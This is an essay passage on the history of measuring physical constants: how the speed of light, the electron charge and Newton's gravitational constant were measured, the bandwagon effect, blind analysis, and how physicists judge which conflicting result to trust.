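
| Year | Source | Value (km/s) | Stated error | Distance from present value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Birge's recommended value | 299,796 | 4 | +3.5 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 | −16.5 |
| 1941 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | 4 | −16.5 |
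| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | +0.5 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | +3.5 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | +0.2 |
| 1957 | International Scientific Radio Union | 299,792.5 | 0.4 | less than 0.1 |
| 1972 | Evenson and colleagues | 299,792.4574 | 0.0011 | less than 0.001 |

In 1941 Birge combined eight results, including corrected versions of Michelson's 1927 measurement and Rosa and Dorsey's. The results agreed about twice as well as their probable errors implied. Birge wrote that after a "hectic history" the value had at last settled down.

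Some physicists explained the falling values differently, proposing that light was slowing down or that its speed rose and fell in a regular cycle. Birge rejected both ideas. He also calculated that five measurements made before 1907 averaged 299,873 km/s, nearly 100 km/s above the newer results, and he doubted that the speed had really changed by that much.

Wartime radar gave the first sign that the earlier value for the speed of light was too low. The British used a system called Oboe to guide bombers by timing radar signals between an aircraft and two ground stations. The distance is the travel time multiplied by the speed of light, so using a speed 16.5 km/s too low makes a 300 km distance come out about 16 m too short. Oboe's engineers noticed the discrepancy and removed most of it by using 299,787.6 km/s.

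Carl Aslakson found the same problem with an American system, Shoran, when he compared its distances with ground surveys. After checking the equipment and the calculations, he worked backwards from the surveyed distances to the speed of light, which came to 299,792.4 km/s. He later learned that Mary Jane Camplair had analysed the discrepancy before him for the Army Map Service, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s. She had also confirmed that the discrepancy varied with distance. A wrong speed causes an error proportional to distance, whereas a fixed delay in the equipment would have added the same number of metres to every measurement.

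Physicists dropped the old value gradually. A 1951 review by Bearden and Watts recommended a figure between the old measurements and the new ones. DuMond and Cohen then left out every measurement before Aslakson's when they calculated the constants as of 1952.

### The bandwagon effect

The bandwagon effect is physicists' term for the tendency of measurements from the same period to agree, even on a wrong value. It puzzled Birge in 1957, because one would hardly expect four different methods to err in the same direction by about the same amount. Bokulich and Bocchi quote an explanation he got from Ernest Lawrence, a Nobel Prize-winning experimental physicist at Berkeley. Lawrence said that a new precision experiment usually has many faults and at first gives results far from the accepted value. The experimenter finds and corrects faults until the result is close to the accepted value, and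 then stops looking.

An experimenter can arrive at a wrong accepted value without any dishonesty. Suppose the true speed is 299,792 km/s, the accepted value is 299,776 km/s, and a new apparatus has three faults, which lower its result by 20, 15 and 17 km/s. It first gives 299,740. The experimenter finds and corrects the first fault, which raises the result to 299,760, and then the second, which raises it to 299,775. This agrees with the accepted value, so the experimenter publishes without finding the third fault. Both corrections were justified, but the experimenter was wrong to treat agreement as a sign that no faults were left.

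Lawrence was speaking from experience and had not studied the experimenters' records, but the published numbers fit the explanation. The four measurements from 1935 to 1941 have a chi-squared of 0.13, while the expected value is 3. If the errors were independent and the stated errors were standard uncertainties, agreement this close would occur only about 1% of the time. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because two of the four measurements were by Anderson, so their errors may not be independent, and some of the stated errors may have been too large.

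Birge probably contributed to the effect. He had already suggested 299,776 ± 4 km/s in 1934, partly from preliminary Laguna Beach data. He later divided those readings into a tight group of good ones and a scattered group of bad ones, and took the ±6 from the good group. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3 km/s, and the published result differs from the present value by only about 1.4 times that amount.

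Thomas Kuhn thought some of this was unavoidable because scientists have to judge a new instrument partly by whether its results agree with existing theory. An experimenter with no idea what to expect could not recognise a broken instrument. But Kuhn also warned that measurements can become self-fulfilling prophecies. An experimenter who is sure of the answer may overlook a fault that produces it.

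### Millikan's value and the viscosity of air

Nobody needed a radar system to find the error in Millikan's value for the charge of the electron, because a second laboratory method disagreed with it. The oil-drop method depends on air resistance. When a drop of radius *a* falls steadily at speed *v*₁, its weight (less the small buoyancy of the air) equals the drag:

(4/3)π*a*³(σ − ρ)*g* = 6πη*av*₁

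Here σ and ρ are the densities of oil and air, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and η is the viscosity of air, which measures how strongly air resists flow. The equation gives the radius, which is proportional to √η. When an electric field *F* then makes the drop rise at speed *v*₂, the electric force has to overcome both weight and drag, so the charge is

*e* = 6πη*a*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/*F*

Since *a* is proportional to √η, the charge is proportional to η^(3/2). A viscosity that is 0.4% too low therefore makes the charge 0.6% too low for every drop, so averaging more drops doesn't reduce the error.

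Millikan understood this risk. In his 1913 paper, *On the Elementary Electrical Charge and the Avogadro Constant*, he wrote that his measurements of different drops agreed so well that any appreciable error had to be in the constant factors of the formula. He had begun to remeasure those factors about three years earlier, but his value for one of them, the viscosity of air, was still wrong.

The x-ray method finds the electron's charge without using the viscosity of air. Physicists measured the wavelength of x-rays with a finely ruled grating, then used the x-rays to find the distance between atoms in a crystal. They calculated the number of atoms in a mole from that distance and the crystal's density. They then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by this number to get the charge of one electron.

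The later values here come from SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time*. The present value is 1.602177 in the same units.

| Year | Source | Value (10⁻¹⁹ C) | Stated error | Distance from present value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan, oil drops | 1.5924 | 0.0017 | −5.8 |
| 1929 | Birge's recommended value | 1.5911 | 0.0016 | −6.9 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin, x-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 | −0.7 |
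| 1931 | Bearden, x-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 | +0.9 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin, x-rays | 1.6028 | 0.0008 | +0.8 |
| 1935 | Söderman, x-rays | 1.6030 | 0.0010 | +0.8 |
| 1935 | Bearden, x-rays | 1.60230 | 0.00017 | +0.7 |
| 1936 | Kellström, oil drops with a new viscosity | 1.6071 | 0.0037 | +1.3 |

Bäcklin's 1929 result was too imprecise to contradict Birge's value. Bearden's 1931 result differed from Birge's by more than six times the combined stated error, which was enough to contradict it, but physicists could still suspect either method. The viscosity measurements of the mid-1930s gave them a reason to blame the oil-drop value.

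The physicist Richard Feynman later described this history as another bandwagon. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) quotes his complaint that experimenters looked for something wrong when they got a number far above Millikan's, and looked less hard when the number was closer. The published values give this little support, because they did not rise gradually from Millikan's. By 1931 they had already reached 1.603, slightly above the present value. They can't show what people left unpublished, though, so Feynman may have been right about some experimenters.

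### Whether a smaller uncertainty is enough

These two histories suggest four reasons to trust a later value over an earlier one: its uncertainty is smaller, independent methods support it, someone has found what was wrong with the earlier value, or further measurements keep agreeing with it.

A smaller uncertainty matters because when two results are equally uncertain, a disagreement between them counts equally against both. Suppose each laboratory claims that the true value is within two standard uncertainties of its result. The claims contradict each other only if the results differ by more than 2(u₁ + u₂), where u₁ and u₂ are the earlier and later standard uncertainties. That threshold is 4u₁ if the uncertainties are equal, but 2.2u₁ if the later one is a tenth of the earlier one.

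By this test, Birge's 1941 value did not contradict his 1929 value. Both had a standard uncertainty of about 5.9 km/s, so a contradiction would have required a gap of nearly 24 km/s, but the gap was 20 km/s. Bergstrand's 1950 value did contradict the 1941 value. It was 16.7 km/s higher, and because its uncertainty was much smaller, a gap of about 12 km/s would have been enough.

Kuhn pointed out that the usual standard for how closely results should agree, which he called "reasonable agreement", varies between fields and over time. In spectroscopy it meant agreement in the first six or eight digits, while in the theory of stellar magnitudes a factor of ten could be good enough. But when a laboratory states an uncertainty, it sets a standard for its own result. Millikan had claimed an uncertainty of about 0.1%, so a gap of 0.6% was a serious problem for him, even though it would be trivial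 for the brightness of a star.

But the stated uncertainty may itself be wrong. Bergstrand's 1949 value had a much smaller stated error than Essen's, yet it was about seven times as far from the present value.

Isaac defends a narrower criterion, precision, by which he means how closely repeated measurements by the same procedure agree. People can assess precision with statistics alone, but estimating systematic errors requires physical theory, and they may not think of every such error. He argues that higher precision eventually breaks up bandwagons. Shoran's readings were so consistent that Aslakson found their mismatch with the ground surveys "shocking". Bergstrand's stated error in 1950 covered only random scatter.

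But as Isaac acknowledges, precision can also start a bandwagon. Birge trusted the Laguna Beach result and Anderson's 1941 result largely because each was so stable over about 3,000 observations. Millikan's oil-drop measurements also agreed very well with one another. Precision makes a conflict between two results harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show which one has the systematic error.

### Methods that share neither a fault nor an expected answer

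In *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, Peebles (2024) suggests treating one method's value for the speed of light as a prediction that quite different methods test. The x-ray measurements tested Millikan's charge in this way. They did not depend on the viscosity of air, so any error in them would have had a different source.

The measurements behind the 1941 speed of light also used different methods, so independence of method is not enough. If Lawrence was right, the experimenters expected the same answer. The radar teams were in a better position because they wanted accurate distances and had no reason to adjust their equipment until it gave a particular speed of light. Camplair and Aslakson also reached nearly the same figure without knowing of each other's work.

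Experimenters can now arrange this deliberately by blinding their analysis, hiding the true result from themselves until they have finished looking for errors. Isaac describes an example from Fermilab, near Chicago, where physicists measured the magnetism of the muon, a particle like the electron but heavier. An outsider secretly changed the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the data, each with an additional hidden shift. They removed these shifts only after every group had finished, and removed the clock's shift only after they had decided to publish.

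Blinding stops people from ending their search for errors once they reach the expected number. But it doesn't reveal an error nobody has thought of, so a blind analysis of Millikan's oil-drop data would still have used the wrong value for the viscosity of air.

### A cause of the right size

The best evidence against an old value is often a specific fault that would have produced the observed error. Correcting the viscosity of air using Kellström's measurement, which did not depend on x-rays, raised the oil-drop value to 1.6071, with a stated error of 0.0037. The correction was in the right direction and roughly the right size. The new value was 1.3 stated errors above Bearden's 1935 x-ray value, so the two methods were now compatible.

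A fault in an earlier measurement justifies overruling it only if the fault explains why the later value differs. In 1941 Birge found a mistake in Michelson's 1927 measurement of the speed of light. Michelson had measured the speed in air and converted it to the speed in a vacuum using the refractive index for a continuous wave instead of the slightly larger one for a pulse. Correcting the mistake raised his result, as the same kind of correction had raised Anderson's 1937 result by 7 km/s and Hüttel's by 3 km/s. This moved Michelson's result further from the new accepted value, so the mistake did not explain why his result was 20 km/s higher than the newer ones.

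People may also search harder for faults in results they already distrust. They will then find more faults in those results, even if the results they trust have just as many. A fair search would mean examining the new measurement as closely as the old one.

Physicists can sometimes overrule an earlier value without finding the cause of its error. Isaac's history of the 1941 value for the speed of light identifies no physical fault shared by the different methods, but by the 1950s the evidence against that value was overwhelming.

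### Agreement that survives better measurement

The agreement on 299,776 km/s lasted for several years, so duration alone is a poor test. The later agreement differs because it held while the measurements became much more precise. From 1935 to 1941, the stated errors of individual results stayed between 6 and 15 km/s. Between 1957 and 1972, the error fell from 0.4 km/s to 0.0011 km/s, a factor of more than 350, and the 1972 value was still well within the 1957 range.

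A bandwagon effect is unlikely to persist after such an improvement, because experimenters can unconsciously steer a result only towards digits that have already been measured, such as 299,792.5. If two laboratories independently find the same new digits, their agreement is strong evidence that they are measuring the speed of light rather than repeating an old answer. Beauchemin and Staley note that other laboratories' results agreed with the 1972 value before metrologists used it to fix the metre in 1983.

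This test can take years to apply fully. In 1950 nobody could know that Bergstrand's value would hold up, but its small margin of error and its agreement with radar measurements already made it the better choice. The judgment against the 1941 value became more secure over the next two decades.

### The gravitational constant in 2026

Newton's gravitational constant, G, gives the strength of the attraction between two masses. Measurements of G disagree badly, and the same tests are much less helpful in judging them.

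One of the most extreme results for the gravitational constant, G, came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France. Its physicists hung small masses from a thin metal strip inside a ring of larger masses and measured how strongly gravity twisted the strip. They published one value in 2001. After rebuilding the apparatus, they published another, which they corrected in 2014. In 2016 they sent the apparatus to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Stephan Schlamminger's team repeated the measurement and published the result in April 2026. The table gives G in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

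| Result | G | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| BIPM, 2001 | 6.67559 | 0.00027 |
| BIPM, 2014 | 6.67554 | 0.00016 |
| Chinese team, 2018, one method | 6.674484 | 0.00008 |
| Chinese team, 2018, another method | 6.674184 | 0.00008 |
| CODATA recommended value, 2022 | 6.67430 | 0.00015 |
| NIST, 2026 | 6.67387 | 0.00038 |

The NIST value is 0.00167 below the 2014 BIPM value, or about 4 times the combined standard uncertainty. The ranges within two standard uncertainties of each result do not overlap, so if G has a single value, at least one of them does not contain it. The NIST value is compatible with the recommended value, which is about one combined standard uncertainty higher.

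Schlamminger worried about steering the result towards BIPM's. According to NIST, a colleague, Patrick Abbott, subtracted a secret number from the measured weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022 but held back when he realised he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024 and soon saw that his result did not match BIPM's. The team analysed the data for nearly two more years before publishing, and that later work could no longer be blind. Still, the team did not report agreement with BIPM, as it would have if it had stopped at the expected answer.

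Should the NIST result overrule the French one? The NIST result's stated uncertainty is more than twice as large. According to a passage from the NIST team's paper, quoted in Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over “big G”* (2026), this reflects "a more complete accounting of systematic limits", not a worse measurement. The stated uncertainty includes an allowance, which metrologists call dark uncertainty, for unexplained scatter among the team's own datasets. The French team may have understated its uncertainty, but that would not show that its value was further from the truth.

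Repeating a measurement with the same apparatus makes a difference between the results easier to trace, because fewer things changed. But the two results may share a fault, so the repeat could not have confirmed the French value as well as an unrelated method would have. BIPM's two results agreed almost perfectly with each other, but a different team running the rebuilt apparatus in another country got a result that did not agree with them.

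Nobody has found a cause large enough to explain the gap between the two results, which is about 250 parts per million. The NIST team found that the small amount of gas left in the vacuum chamber pushes on the balance, an effect that earlier reports had not described. This push is about 1.4 units, compared with about 31,000 for gravity's twist on the copper masses, or 45 parts per million. Misjudging a distance by a thousandth of a millimetre would change G by a little over a dozen parts per million, so a distance error would have to be nearly 20 times as large to explain the gap.

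Physicists have identified a fault in some other measurements of G. Many experiments time the swings of a mass on a twisting fibre. Kuroda showed in 1995 that energy losses in the fibre can make the result too high by a calculable amount, as Mohr and colleagues explain in the 2010 CODATA adjustment. *Measurement of Newton's Constant Using a Torsion Balance with Angular Acceleration Feedback* describes an experiment that avoids this by turning the whole balance so that the fibre hardly twists. In *Atmospheric Newtonian noise in torsion-balance measurements of the gravitational constant G*, Mohanta and Shikano (2026) estimate that the effect of the changing gravitational pull of the air around the laboratory is smaller than present uncertainties, so it can't explain the disagreement.

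### Why nobody can say which results are wrong

*Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic* (Kumar, October 2026) analyses the sixteen measurements behind the recommended value of G. Their chi-squared is 195.7, but it would be about 15 if their uncertainties were correct. The CODATA committee multiplied every uncertainty by 3.9 to make the results compatible, and Kumar's method gives a factor of about 3.5.

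Removing the 2014 BIPM result lowers chi-squared by a third, to 132.1, but the expected value for the remaining fifteen results is about 14. Their uncertainties would still have to be about 3 times as large to account for the disagreement. So if G has one value, at least one of those fifteen reports must also be faulty.

Kumar does not call any individual measurement wrong, and his method could not show that one was. Multiplying all the uncertainties by 3 treats every laboratory as equally overconfident. But the results might also disagree because most of the uncertainties are right and a few are much too small, as happens in other fields. Kumar compared four ways of enlarging the uncertainties. Multiplying them all by the same factor did best, but none of the four allowed for a few bad results among many good ones.

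The same difficulty affects his verdict on the NIST measurement. With the uncertainties that the team stated for its four separate configurations, before any allowance for dark uncertainty, the measurement conflicts sharply with the fifteen older results. The disagreement becomes unremarkable if he multiplies both the old and the new uncertainties by 3, but the conflict remains if he enlarges only the uncertainty of the older average. Which calculation is right depends on whether the NIST team understated its uncertainties as much as earlier teams did, which is part of what people want to find out.

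The four configurations do show that something was wrong inside the apparatus. The team used two sets of masses, copper and sapphire, and took measurements with each in two ways. In one, it let the strip twist freely. In the other, it held the balance still with a voltage and calculated gravity's pull from that voltage.

| Masses | Method | G (10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻²) |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | Free twist | 6.674021 |
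| Copper | Held by voltage | 6.673642 |
| Sapphire | Free twist | 6.673636 |
| Sapphire | Held by voltage | 6.672637 |

In its announcement, NIST calls the copper and sapphire results "virtually identical", but the two results measured with the voltage differ by about 150 parts per million. Kumar finds that the four values scatter nearly three times as much as their stated uncertainties allow.

He also finds that the free method gives a slightly larger twisting force than the voltage method, by about the same amount for both materials. The difference is 1.92 ± 0.22 piconewton metres, too large to be chance. It amounts to about 61 parts per million for copper and about 137 for sapphire, which is less dense and so produces a weaker gravitational twist.

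Both of NIST's methods used the same masses in the same laboratory, so a difference between them is much more likely to come from the apparatus than from gravity behaving in some unknown way. Unknown physics could in principle lead different laboratories to different values without any of them being wrong. Bokulich and Bocchi quote a 2017 review by Rothleitner and Schlamminger that lists it as the most exciting but least likely explanation of the scatter.

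The difference doesn't show which method is wrong. The free method's values for G may need to come down, the voltage method's may need to go up, or both may be slightly wrong. Even the full correction to the copper results would be only about a quarter of the gap between NIST and BIPM.

Kumar proposes a test in which a laboratory moves the masses closer together, so that gravity twists the strip harder. If the unexplained force stays the same, doubling the gravitational twist should halve the relative difference between the methods, from 62 to 31 parts per million for copper. If the fault is a calibration error that grows with the twist, the relative difference should stay at about 67 parts per million. The result would show what kind of fault to look for in balances of this design, but not what is wrong with results from other designs.

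Schlamminger told Refractor, in *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure*, that physicists would have to examine each earlier experiment to learn whether the residual gas had affected it. That may be impossible where the apparatus no longer exists or the records are incomplete. A precise result from an unrelated method would help more, especially if the team analysed it blind and others reproduced its new digits. Kumar's model predicts that the next independent result will typically differ from the present average by about three times its own stated uncertainty. If several new results instead agree within their stated uncertainties, physicists will have much better grounds for saying which old ones were wrong.
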